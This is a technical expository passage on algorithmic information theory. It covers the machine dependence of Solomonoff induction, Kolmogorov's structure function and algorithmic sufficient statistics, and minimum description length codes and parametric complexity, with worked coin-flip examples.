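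The modified computer is intuitively unnatural, and Müller tried to define this mathematically. The modified computer can emulate the ordinary one with one extra bit, whereas the ordinary one needs about a million bits to emulate the modified one. Müller therefore considered a process in which universal computers emulate one another at random. The process should rarely reach unnatural computers, and the share of time it spends at each computer could serve as that computer's weight.

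Müller proved that for the set of all computers this process never settles into stable shares. He constructed a chain of computers in which each emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the process can move along the chain forever. Some restricted sets of computers have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set. Renaming the output strings turns one suitable set into another equally good one, and Müller takes this as a sign that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail. He hasn't proved that, but nobody has found a way to remove it.

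Hutter has suggested requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but this leaves open how to choose the reference machine. Averaging over machines doesn't help either. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), mixing over all universal machines produces the same class of priors as using single machines.

A bad choice of machine does the most harm when the learner also acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a prior that gives a large weight to a world where the agent never gets reward again if it breaks a fixed rule of behaviour. While the agent follows the rule, this world produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence lowers its weight.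 The agent follows the rule until the reward it expects falls below a small threshold. If the rule is to predict every third bit correctly and get the others wrong, the agent does worse than random guessing.

The machine behind this prior doesn't have to be very strange. With a threshold of 1 percent of the maximum reward, it can emulate the original machine using 7 extra bits. Extra exploration can reduce the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts as if it were true.

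A predictor that doesn't act is safer, because its predictions don't affect the data it receives. Leike and Hutter confirm that changing the machine then changes the bound on errors only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that other methods may do better on short sequences, and proposes also giving the predictor previous or common knowledge. This should help if the machine's peculiarities show up while the predictor is processing that knowledge. But the bound covers only the total errors, not when they occur, so a peculiarity like Müller's random string could still cause errors later.

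Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective way to choose the machine, but eventually accepted the choice as subjective and treated it as a way to express prior information. This is reasonable, but it means abandoning the claim that the prior is the same for everyone.

### What the guarantee owes to simplicity

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the convergence result would not justify a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg argued this in 2016 using a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter. The theorem shows that feeding random bits to universal machines yields exactly the same predictors as mixing all sources that a program can approximate from below, with weights that a program can also approximate. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing prior weights.

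The convergence result holds for any mixture that gives the true source a positive weight. A prior that put half of its weight on one very complicated source and divided the rest among the others would converge too. M is reliable on computable sources because it includes them all. Sterkenburg writes that "We got out what we put in, after all," since the argument assumes from the start that the source is computable.

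His objection is sound, although a weak preference for simplicity is unavoidable. The weights on an infinite list add up to at most 1, so only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight above any given positive value. If a program can approximate the weights from below, then by the argument behind the coding theorem, the weight of each hypothesis H is at most a constant times 2^(−K(H)). Very complex hypotheses therefore get very small weights under any such prior. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, so this bound doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses to prefer on a small data set.

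The length of a source's description affects how quickly a learner converges. A learner that gives the true source weight w needs at most log₂ (1/w) extra bits, so a learner whose prior favours short programs converges quickly if the true source has a short program. The theorem doesn't establish whether real sources have short programs on a given machine, which is an empirical question.

### Computable approximations

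Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the usual replies to two objections to Solomonoff induction don't work together. Defenders answer worries about the choice of machine by pointing to convergence, and worries about uncomputability by pointing to approximations.

Suppose the data so far are ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, the program that prints 0s forever is shorter than the one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. In a language with different basic operations, the second program could be shorter, so the priors based on these languages may disagree about the next bit. The disagreement almost surely disappears as more data arrive, because each prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

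Computable priors don't have this property. By the diagonal argument, each gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, and two priors can exclude different ones. For example, the fair coin's distribution gives probability zero to the sequence of all 0s, and always predicts the next 0 with probability one half. Another computable prior might give that sequence probability one. If the data are all 0s, their predictions will always differ. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

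Neth argues that requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid. He also doubts that the learner's real prior can be M, with the approximation only a tool for calculating it, because a physical agent could never compute or act on M.

The dilemma refutes the claim that a usable prior can be universal, but a learner can choose what to give up. A mixture over all programs that run within a given time limit is computable, and it gives zero probability only to sequences that no program can produce within that limit. Two learners that use the same time limit but weight the programs differently would still come to agree on any sequence generated by one of those programs.

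Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for real methods to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate it is empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and finite limits. He thinks it more useful to examine the assumptions that every computable learner has to make. The inequality behind Solomonoff's guarantee holds for any list of sources, not just a universal one. A mixture needs at most log₂ (1/w) bits more than a source with weight w, so we can examine the learner's assumptions by looking at the list and its weights.

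## Structure and noise in a single description

String A, the 1,000 flips with 700 heads in no particular order, takes 886 bits to describe. Ten of those bits state the number of heads, which a learner can use to predict further flips of the same coin. The other 876 only record which arrangement of heads occurred. The universal distribution doesn't separate the two parts, because it depends only on total program length. Fair coin flips have a higher complexity than string A, although they contain nothing to learn.

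### Kolmogorov's two-part description

Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate structure from noise in the early 1970s, in a talk of which he published only a short abstract. His description of a string x has two parts. The first is the shortest program that prints a complete list of some finite set S containing x. The second is the position of x in that list, which takes log₂ |S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. Since this two-part code is one way to describe x,

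K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂ |S|, up to a constant.

The set S is the model, and a learner that uses it as a code assigns equal probability to every member of S. Allowing other computable distributions as models changes the results only by terms of order log n for strings of n bits.

The program for S has to halt once it has printed the whole list. Vereshchagin and Shen explain that if it could keep producing members without ever signalling the end, the set of all strings with complexity at most K(x) would be an excellent model of any x. That set takes very few bits to specify, and the position of x in it takes about K(x) bits, so every string would have almost no structure.

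Here are some two-part codes for string A. The figures take the length of 1,000 as known and leave out constants.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 625 to 750 heads | 3 | 950 | 953 |
| 688 to 750 heads | 4 | 891 | 895 |
| Exactly 700 heads | 10 | 876 | 886 |
| 700 heads, and the first 100 bits of A's position | 110 | 776 | 886 |
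| String A alone | 886 | 0 | 886 |

Kolmogorov's structure function gives the shortest possible second part for each limit α on the complexity of the model:

h(α) = the smallest log₂ |S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

With a model of α bits, the position needs at least K(x) − α bits, up to a constant, because no description of x is shorter than K(x). For string A, the shortest position comes close to this limit once the model has about 10 bits. After that, each extra bit in the model removes only one bit from the position, so the model is only fitting accidents of the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

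A model whose two-part code is as short as K(x), up to a small tolerance, is an algorithmic sufficient statistic. The name comes from Ronald Fisher, who wanted a statistic to summarise all the relevant information in a sample. For coin flips, the number of heads does this. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, 2001) points out that a sufficient statistic may also contain irrelevant information. For normally distributed measurements, the overall mean is sufficient, but so is the pair of means for the odd- and even-numbered measurements. The simplest sufficient statistic is called minimal, and its complexity is the amount of structural information in x.

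The last three models in the table are all sufficient for string A, and "exactly 700 heads" is the simplest of them. It splits the description of A into about 10 bits of structure and 876 bits of noise. Grünwald and Vitányi confirm that the set of strings with a given number of 1s is the minimal sufficient statistic for most of its members.

A string of 1,000 heads has almost no structural information, because a program of constant length prints it. A string of 1,000 fair coin flips is at the opposite extreme of complexity but also has almost none, because its best model is the set of all strings of that length, and all 1,000 bits are noise. The split between structure and noise also differs from the saving, because String A's saving changes with the baseline but its 10 bits of structure don't.

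In the late 1980s, Moshe Koppel defined a similar quantity, which he called sophistication. He replaced the set S with a program that halts on every input, and the position with an input that makes the program print x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such program whose length plus that of its input is close to K(x) bits. Koppel described a random object as "maximally complex but completely lacking in structure". The program must halt on every input because otherwise a universal interpreter could serve as the model for every x, with the shortest program for x as its input.

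Both definitions can count information needed for prediction as noise. Suppose an irregular block of 100 flips repeats ten times. The model could contain the block itself, leaving nothing for the position to specify. Or the model could be the set of all strings that repeat some 100-flip block ten times, with a 100-bit position to identify this one. The total length is the same, but the second model is much simpler, so the contents of the block count as noise, even though predicting the remaining flips requires them.

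It helps to think of the model as a predictor. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi turn any set into a predictor. The probability of each possible next bit is the fraction of members matching the data so far that continue with that bit. For "exactly 700 heads", these are the probabilities for drawing cards without replacement from a pack of 700 heads and 300 tails. The predictor's total code length for any member of the set is exactly log₂ |S|. They also prove the converse, so h(α) is, up to logarithmic terms, the code length achieved by the best predictor of complexity α. For the repeated block, this predictor gives each of the first 100 flips a probability of one half and predicts the other 900 with certainty. Structural information measures only what the predictor must contain before the data arrive, not what it learns from them.

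### Short codes and typical data

A good model of data x is a set S in which x looks like an ordinary member, with no regularity left over. A short two-part code doesn't obviously show that a model is good in this sense. The randomness deficiency, log₂ |S| − K(x|S), measures this directly and is close to zero when x is typical of S. Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate typicality with a picture of rain. A sender with little bandwidth can transmit just the fact that it is raining and let the receiver place the drops at random. If the original picture was typical of rain, the new one serves just as well.

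Let β(α) be the smallest deficiency that any model of complexity at most α achieves. The main theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi is that

β(α) = h(α) + α − K(x), up to terms of order log n.

The right-hand side is the number of bits by which the best two-part code at that level of complexity exceeds the shortest program. The model with the shortest two-part code at each level therefore also makes the data as typical as possible. This holds for every string, not just with high probability, even if the true source is not among the models.

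To see why this needs proof, take the set of all strings with 700 heads and remove one irregular string other than A. String A is still typical of what remains. But the model now has to specify the missing string, which takes about 876 bits, so the two-part code has 1,762 bits instead of 886. In general, up to logarithmic terms,

K(S) + log₂ |S| − K(x) = deficiency + K(S|x).

The last term is information in the model that can't be obtained from the data. The theorem follows if we can always find an equally good model without such information.

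A counting argument shows that it is. Suppose x has a model of complexity i with 2^j members, and K(S|x) is k bits. A program that is given x can list all the models of x with these parameters, so there must be about 2^k of them, or else S would have a shorter description given x. At most about 2^(i + j) memberships exist in all sets of this kind, so at most 2^(i + j − k) strings can belong to 2^k sets each. Cut the list of those strings into batches of 2^j. There are about 2^(i − k) batches, so naming the one that contains x takes only i − k bits. This batch is a new model with the same size as the old one and k fewer bits of complexity. (The last batch may never fill up, a complication that Vereshchagin and Shen handle by also listing strings that belong to half as many sets.)

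The theorem is useful because nobody can calculate a model's deficiency. Trying programs that print x from S gives only lower bounds, which can't show that the deficiency is small. No program can approximate β(α) steadily from above or below, but a search through all programs, like the one for K, gives steadily better upper bounds on the length of the shortest two-part code. The logarithmic terms weaken the theorem's guarantee for small samples. For 1,000 flips, log₂ n is about 10 bits, as much as all the structure in string A.

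The guarantee also covers only the shortest code, not the codes found on the way to it. Pieter Adriaans and Vitányi warned in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* (2009) that a search can find shorter and shorter codes while the fit of the models gets worse. Suppose a search first finds a needlessly long 200-bit program for the set of strings with 700 heads, giving a two-part code of 1,076 bits. The search then finds the set of all strings, which gives a code of 1,000 bits. The new code is 76 bits shorter, but string A's deficiency has risen from about 0 to 114 bits.

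Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that this can't happen in an exhaustive search if the old model's program was already the shortest for its set and the code shrinks by more than a fixed multiple of log n. But a learner has no general way to tell whether a program is the shortest. No algorithm can find a minimal sufficient statistic, even given both x and K(x).

### Strings without a simple model

Kolmogorov's abstract distinguishes two senses of "random". A string may be random only in the negative sense that it has no short description, or it may also be a typical member of some simple set, like a sequence of coin flips. He called strings of the second kind stochastic. A counting argument shows that non-stochastic strings also exist.

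Fewer than 2^300,001 sets have a complexity of at most 300,000 bits. Those with at most 2^699,998 members can't together contain every million-bit string. Let x be the first million-bit string that none of them contains. Any set within the complexity limit that contains x must then have more than 2^699,998 members. But x has a complexity of only about 300,000 bits, since a program could find it if given the program of up to 300,000 bits that runs longest before halting. The deficiency of x relative to every set within the limit that contains it is therefore at least about 400,000 bits, so x is typical only for a model about as complex as x itself.

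Even nearly incompressible strings can lack a simple model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that some million-bit strings have a complexity only about 1,000 bits below their length, but any model that captures those 1,000 bits is nearly as complex as the string.

Nobody can give an explicit example of such a string. The recipe above requires knowing which programs halt, and any short program that printed the string would give it a simple model, the set containing only that string. According to Vereshchagin and Shen, even a randomised algorithm produces an n-bit string that needs a model of more than α bits with probability at most 2^(−α) times a power of n and a constant that depends on the algorithm.

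Levin knew about these strings in the 1970s but never published his results, because he didn't believe such strings could exist in the world. Vereshchagin and Vitányi were less sure, and suggested that they might be common when a complex process produces a small sample. The probability bound supports Levin's view. If simple laws and chance produced the complex process, then the laws, the process and its output together are one long run of a simple randomised algorithm, so the bound applies.

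In the same theory, structural information can depend heavily on the tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because K is defined only up to a constant. In the table for string A, a tolerance of 9 bits is enough to admit the model with 688 to 750 heads, which reduces the structure from 10 bits to 4. A tolerance of 114 bits reduces it to zero.

Much larger jumps are possible, since Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the structure function can have any shape that meets a few obvious constraints. For example, there is a million-bit string of complexity 500,000 for which a trivial model gives a total of 501,000 bits, and no model improves on this until the model itself takes 400,000 bits. The string's structural information is about 400,000 bits with a tolerance of 900 bits, and close to zero with a tolerance of 1,100. Such a string would almost never arise by chance, so the smaller shifts matter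 more in practice.

### Models that describe halting programs

A more damaging objection is about what minimal models contain. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi linked these models to the halting problem, and Vereshchagin examined the link further in 2009.

We can list the strings of complexity at most m in the order in which they appear when we run all programs. If there are 13 such strings, for example, we cut the list into blocks of 8, 4 and 1, because 13 = 8 + 4 + 1. The block that contains x is a model of x, and specifying it requires only m and the first few binary digits of the total number of strings. Vereshchagin and Shen call these blocks standard descriptions. They show that for any model of x, some standard description has complexity and two-part code length that are no greater, up to logarithmic terms.

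A standard description with a complexity of i bits contains essentially the same information as the number of strings with complexity at most i. Anyone who knows that number can run all programs until that many strings have appeared. Any program of up to about i bits still running at that point will never halt. So the model amounts to a table of which programs halt, and it depends on x only through the model's size. Where the structure function drops steeply, every model with the same parameters contains this same information.

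Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of a scratched old recording. Finding its minimal sufficient statistic may not restore the recording by separating the original music (the model) from the scratches (the position in the model), because two different recordings could have the same minimal model, which would contain facts about halting programs instead of music. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) adds that a minimal sufficient statistic can also carry information unrelated to halting, which it describes as noise.

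The data we are likely to meet can be treated as the output of a simple random process, and by the probability bound such output almost always has a model of only a few times log n bits. The theorem about halting implies little about a model this small, but the model is also too small to hold a melody. The irregular details of the music become part of the position, like the contents of the repeated block. Structural information is therefore either very small or made up largely of facts about halting, and a learner is looking for neither.

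### Restricting the models

One repair is to allow only certain kinds of model, such as Hamming balls. A Hamming ball is the set of all strings that differ from a central string in at most a given number of places. A good Hamming ball for the scratched recording has the music as its centre and the scratches as the differences. Specifying the ball requires specifying the music, so the music counts as structure as long as including it shortens the total description. Vereshchagin and Shen report that the shortest two-part code still gives the most typical model, up to logarithmic terms, for any class of sets that a program can list and whose members can be covered efficiently by smaller sets in the class.

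What counts as structure depends on the model class, which somebody has to choose. Gács and colleagues make a similar point about a painting, whose relevant information could be the image, the brush strokes or finer detail, depending on what interests the viewer.

Another repair keeps all sets as candidates but requires a short program that computes the model from the data and halts on every input. Vereshchagin and Shen call models that meet this requirement strong. "Exactly 700 heads" is a strong model, because a program can count the heads in any string and return the set of strings with the same count. Strong models are essentially the parts of simple partitions of the set of all strings. The requirement rules out some of the unwanted models. Alexey Milovanov proved that certain strings have a good strong model while no standard description of similar size is strong.

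But the requirement can also rule out every good model. For some strings of 900,000 bits, the best ordinary model takes 300,000 bits to describe, and the string's position in it takes another 300,000. Any strong model of such a string differs from one of these figures by about 300,000 bits, even if we allow the program that computes the model from the data to be almost 300,000 bits long. Requiring strong models doesn't help with the music either, because the set of all strings is a strong model and is still the simplest one for irregular data.

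Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, use the same split to define what a whole adds to its parts. Let x consist of two parts, a and b, and let m_x, m_a and m_b be the simplest models that give the shortest two-part codes for x, a and b. The new structure in the whole is

C = K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole given the models of the parts.

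Elmoznino and colleagues explain this with computer programs, where the model is a library of reusable functions. The best library for two unrelated programs is just their two libraries together, so C is about zero. C is also about zero if the second program only uses functions already in the first one's library. But suppose each program contains the same long piece of code once. Moving that code into a library function makes neither program shorter on its own, but it shortens the two combined, so the combined library contains a new function. Repeating the comparison at larger and larger scales gives a profile of where new structure appears. They also searched for strings and images with chosen profiles, using approximations that a computer can calculate, and found nested patterns and images that resemble abstract art.

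The repeated block is a problem for this definition too. Let a and b both be the same irregular string of 500 flips. The simplest model of each part is the set of all 500-flip strings, and the simplest model of the whole is the set of all strings whose halves are equal. Describing that model takes only a few bits, so C is tiny, although joining the parts saves about 500 bits. In the library example, the shared code counts as new structure only if the model has to include it explicitly, which an unrestricted model class doesn't require. The library interpretation therefore depends on choosing a suitable model class, just as restoring the recording depended on using Hamming balls.

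## Minimum description length with a chosen model class

Restricting the models also lets a computer find the shortest description. In Rissanen's minimum description length (MDL) principle, a statistician chooses a class of models in advance, such as all biased coins, and looks for the shortest description of the data that the class allows. Ideal MDL instead searches all programs. Grünwald accepts that the restricted method will always miss the regularity in some data. For example, a learner whose class contains only coins uses about 887 bits to describe string B, the block HHHHHHHTTT repeated 100 times, although 15 bits are enough.

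From here on, a model is a single probability distribution and a model class is a set of them. Write Q_θ for the model with parameter θ, such as a coin that lands on heads with probability θ. The coin that best fits string A, the 1,000 flips with 700 heads in no particular order, has θ = 0.7 and gives A a code length of 881.3 bits. A learner can't simply use that code, because nobody knows which coin will fit best until the flips have arrived. The regret of a code Q is the number of extra bits that it spends for this reason:

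regret = −log₂ Q(x) − min_θ (−log₂ Q_θ(x)).

A good code for a class has a small regret on every string, whichever model turns out to fit.

### Four codes for one class

The oldest solution is a two-part code, which is Kolmogorov's two-part description with the models limited to the chosen class. The learner names a coin and then encodes the flips with it. Naming one of the 1,001 possible shares of heads takes 10 bits, so the total for string A is 891 bits. The learner can shorten this by naming the coin less precisely. If it reserves names for only 32 coins, with θ = 1/64, 3/64 and so on up to 63/64, a name takes 5 bits. The nearest of these, θ = 45/64, describes A almost as well as the best coin, so the total falls to 886.3 bits.

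But equal spacing works badly near 0 and 1. On a run of 1,000 heads, the 32-coin code uses 28 more bits than a code based on a two-headed coin. About 50 coins, spaced more closely near the ends, keep the regret below roughly 6.4 bits on every string of 1,000 flips. For n flips, the spacing should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, because the share of heads varies by about that much from sample to sample, and finer distinctions between coins would only fit chance variation.

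A Bayesian mixture averages over all the coins instead of naming one, as the universal distribution does with programs. With the same weights, it never needs more bits than the two-part code. If all values of θ between 0 and 1 have equal weight, the average for a string with h heads is

∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ = 1 / ((n + 1) × number of strings with h heads).

This is the code that states the number of heads and then the position, and it takes 886.1 bits for string A. It has no parameter, but it is a mixture of all possible coins.

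In 1987 the Russian information theorist Yuri Shtarkov found the code with the smallest worst-case regret. Ideally, each string would get the probability that its own best-fitting model gives it. Those values add up to more than 1, so Shtarkov divided them by their sum:

Q(x) = max_θ Q_θ(x) / Σ_y max_θ Q_θ(y),

where y runs over all strings of the same length as x. This is the normalised maximum likelihood code. Its regret is the logarithm of the denominator, which is the same for every x. No other code can do better in the worst case. A different distribution must give some string a lower probability than Shtarkov's does, since both add up to 1, and on that string its regret is higher. For 1,000 coin flips the denominator is 40.3, so the regret is 5.3 bits and string A takes 886.6.

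The fourth code is prequential, meaning it predicts in sequence. Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid both proposed it in 1984. The learner predicts each flip from the earlier ones, encodes the outcome in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that outcome, and updates its estimate before the next flip. The observed share of heads is a bad estimate here because after two tails it gives heads a probability of zero, and if the third flip is heads, the code length is infinite. Laplace recommended (h + 1)/(m + 2) after h heads in m flips, as if the learner had already seen one head and one tail. Adding a half to each count instead of one gives (h + ½)/(m + 1).

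For coins, the prequential codes are mixtures. Laplace's rule gives every string the same code length as the mixture with equal weights. The rule that adds a half to each count matches the mixture with weights proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended on other grounds. For most model classes, prequential codes match mixtures only approximately.

This table gives the regret of each code in bits on strings of 1,000 flips:

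| Code | 500 heads | 700 heads | 1,000 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, 1,001 coins | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Two-part, 32 equally spaced coins | 5.7 | 5.0 | 27.7 |
| Equal weights, or Laplace's rule | 4.7 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| Jeffreys's weights, or adding a half | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Shtarkov's code guarantees a worst case of 5.3 bits over all strings, but it isn't the shortest code for string A. It also requires knowing the number of flips in advance and summing over all possible strings, which is often impractical. A prequential code requires neither, so it also works for models as complicated as neural networks. It resembles cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, but it predicts every item exactly once and never uses later items to predict earlier ones.

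### Parametric complexity

The logarithm of Shtarkov's denominator depends on the class and the amount of data but not on which data arrive. Rissanen used it as a measure of how complex a class is, now known as parametric complexity. The code length of the data is then the code length under the best-fitting model plus the complexity of the class. For well-behaved classes with k parameters and a large number n of data items,

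complexity ≈ (k/2) log₂ (n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ.

I(θ) is the Fisher information, a k-by-k matrix that measures how sharply each data item distinguishes θ from nearby values. For a coin it is the single number 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and the integral of its square root from 0 to 1 is π. With n = 1,000, the two terms are about 3.7 and 1.7 bits, which before rounding add up to the 5.3 bits in the table.

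Grünwald explains the complexity as a count of the models that can be distinguished using the data. Take a class with two coins, one fair and one with a 70 percent chance of heads. For a single flip, the highest probability either coin gives is 0.7 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so Shtarkov's sum is 1.2. The complexity is only 0.26 bits because one flip hardly distinguishes the coins. With more flips, the sum approaches 2 and the complexity approaches 1 bit, which is enough to name one of two coins. By the same count, 1,000 flips distinguish about 40 of the infinitely many possible coins.

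Two classes with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in complexity. Stevens's law, y = ax^b, and Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b), are two classic psychological laws for how perceived brightness y depends on light intensity x. In 2000, Jay Myung, Vijay Balasubramanian and Mark Pitt generated many samples of four noisy observations from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67 percent of them, although it was the wrong law. Stevens's law can fit more patterns of noise, and its larger complexity term corrects for this.

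A popular shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion, keeps only the term (k/2) log₂ n and so assigns the two laws the same complexity. Grünwald reports that the criterion often performs poorly for this reason. Even the full approximation requires k to be much smaller than n.

### How much a Markov chain should remember

Suppose the learner also doesn't know whether a flip depends on earlier flips. A Markov chain of order r predicts each flip from the r flips before it, so it has 2^r parameters, one for each possible recent history. Order 0 is the biased coin. A higher order always fits at least as well as a lower one. At order 30, some chain will almost certainly fit string A perfectly, because no stretch of 30 irregular flips is likely to occur twice. Choosing the best-fitting chain would mean memorising the string using about a billion parameters.

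A prequential code prevents this. The learner spends one bit on each of the first r flips and then applies the rule with a half separately to each history. The code lengths in bits are as follows:

| Order | Parameters | String A (average) | String B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 887 | 887 |
| 1 | 2 | 890 | 699 |
| 2 | 4 | 896 | 608 |
| 3 | 8 | 906 | 389 |
| 7 | 128 | about 985 | 48 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1,000 | 71 |

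On string A, the second parameter improves the best fit by only 0.7 bits on average, while learning its value takes about four bits, so order 0 is best. At order 30, every history is new, so the learner gives each symbol probability one half and saves nothing over copying out the string. An order-30 chain fits the string perfectly, but the learner can't identify it before making its predictions.

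Order 7 is best for string B because seven flips are just enough to tell where in the block the next flip falls. Only ten histories occur, so the other 118 parameters take no bits. The description is still three times as long as the repeating code's 15 bits, because the class of Markov chains cannot express "repeat this block".

The learner also has to state the order. One simple code for whole numbers uses 1 bit for order 0, 7 bits for order 7 and about 11 for order 30, which doesn't change the choices here. Counting these bits is essential when there are infinitely many classes. If each class contained just one chain, every parametric complexity would be zero, and a learner that didn't count the bits needed to name the class would again memorise the data.

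How the learner encodes the parameters also affects the result. Grünwald first tries a crude code that encodes each of a chain's parameters to full precision, which takes 10 bits per parameter for 1,000 flips. A learner using that code would reject an extra parameter that improves the fit by 7 bits, but would usually accept it with one of the better codes. Shtarkov's code removes this arbitrariness because its code lengths don't change if we describe the same models with different parameters, such as odds instead of probabilities.

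### When the complexity is infinite

Shtarkov's sum is finite for coin flips, but for many common classes it is not. Take normally distributed measurements with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean. (For measurements, an integral replaces the sum.) Wherever the data lie on the number line, some mean fits them equally well, so each stretch of the line contributes the same amount to the integral, and the line never ends. If the observed average is known to lie between a and b, the integral is

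(b − a)√n / (σ√(2π)).

For 100 measurements with σ = 1, limits of ±10 give a complexity of 6.3 bits, and limits of ±1,000 give 13 bits. Each doubling of the range adds one bit. A learner could choose the limits after seeing the data, but would then have to state them, and any code for the limits uses fewer bits for some limits than for others.

The more general repair is a luckiness function v(θ), a stated preference among parameter values. It enters Shtarkov's formula in two places:

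Q(x) = max_θ Q_θ(x)v(θ) / Σ_y max_θ Q_θ(y)v(θ).

Any v that makes the denominator finite will do, and its values need not add up to 1. The learner is lucky if the best-fitting θ has a high v, because the regret is then small. Suppose v is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. For 100 measurements of the same kind, the regret is 6.6 bits if their average is 0, 7.4 bits if it is 10 and 24.7 bits if it is 50.

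In this example the code is identical to that of a Bayesian mixture whose weights follow the same bell curve, so the statistician again faces a choice much like choosing a prior. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* argues that the two choices differ in meaning. A Bayesian who gives a model a high prior probability thinks it is likely to be true, or at least that it is best to act as if it were. A high luckiness value may only express the hope that a simple model will predict well while data are scarce, even if the statistician expects a more complicated one to predict better later. This distinction is real, but it doesn't change the code lengths. Two learners with different luckiness functions can choose different models from the same small data set, just as two Bayesians with different priors can.

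To reduce the freedom in choosing v, *Minimum Description Length Revisited* suggests setting aside the first few measurements and using them to define v for the rest. We must still choose which measurements count as the first few, but this choice should matter little in a large sample.

The problem is worse when a class has more parameters than there are data. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, consider linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of inputs. With enough weights, some model in the class fits any data perfectly, so the complexity is infinite. Limiting the range of the data makes the complexity finite, but it then depends only on the size of that range, not on the number of parameters or the inputs.

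Dwivedi and colleagues instead take a family of luckiness functions that favour small weights, and define complexity using the one that gives the fewest expected extra bits. For random, normally distributed inputs, this complexity grows in proportion to the number of parameters while there are fewer parameters than data points, and beyond that only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Counting parameters can therefore greatly overstate the complexity of a large class, although this result depends on the family of luckiness functions they chose.

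How a learner divides a large class into smaller ones also depends on preference. For example, the usual one-parameter subclass of the first-order Markov chains is the set of biased coins, but a learner could instead use the chains that repeat the previous flip with a fixed probability, whichever face it showed. Grünwald concedes that MDL has no precise rule for making these divisions and that different divisions can lead to different conclusions from small samples. He replies that every method of selecting among classes has this difficulty, and that treating all models alike would mean picking the best fit and memorising the data.

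### Bayesian inference and minimum message length

Bayesian statisticians compare two classes by the average probability each gives to the data, which is equivalent to comparing their code lengths under the mixture code. With Jeffreys's weights, the mixture code and Shtarkov's code become indistinguishable in large samples for many standard classes, so Bayesian and minimum description length methods will select the same class in those cases.

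MDL permits codes that are not mixtures, including Shtarkov's, while a Bayesian must use a prior. The Bayesian may choose whichever prior expresses his beliefs, whereas MDL prefers weights that keep the worst-case regret low. Grünwald also sees a conceptual advantage for MDL when a statistician uses models known to be false, such as a spam filter that treats the words of an email as independent. If a prior over such models represents beliefs, it implies certainty that one of them is true, which the statistician doesn't believe. MDL can treat the same prior as a set of codeword lengths, which doesn't require any of the models to be true.

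Wallace's minimum message length principle looks similar to MDL, but Wallace and his colleagues considered it fully Bayesian. It always uses a two-part message and minimises the expected length under the statistician's own prior, whereas MDL minimises the worst-case regret. The two-part form is useful when someone needs a single answer. For example, a biologist inferring an evolutionary tree can't do much with a weighted average of many trees. Picking the parameter value with the highest posterior density also gives a single answer, but that answer can change when we measure the same parameter on a different scale. Minimum message length avoids this problem. In practice, it often gives results similar to those of MDL.

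### When a model in the class is true

Rissanen rejected the idea that statistics should search for the true source of the data. In his foreword to Grünwald's 2007 book, he wrote that the objective is a good explanation of the data. Most statisticians will still want to know whether choosing the shortest description would find the true source if it were in the model class. Grünwald treats this as a sanity check, because a method that fails in this ideal case shouldn't be trusted in harder ones.

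Suppose a learner uses a two-part code, and one Markov chain on its list produces the data. With probability one, the learner eventually settles on the true chain, whatever code it uses for naming chains, provided that the code doesn't change with the sample size. This happens because a false chain's disadvantage grows with the data, while the number of bits needed to name each chain stays fixed. The result holds even for an infinite list, because the no-hypercompression inequality makes it very unlikely that a false chain encodes the data in far fewer bits than the true one. The sample may have to be very large if the true chain has a long name.

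In 1991, Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved a much more general result, which also shows that the estimates approach the truth quickly. Their theorem requires slightly longer names than Kraft's inequality does. If w is the weight corresponding to a model's name, the sum of w^η over all models must be finite for some η below 1. The theorem also requires enough weight on models close to the truth.

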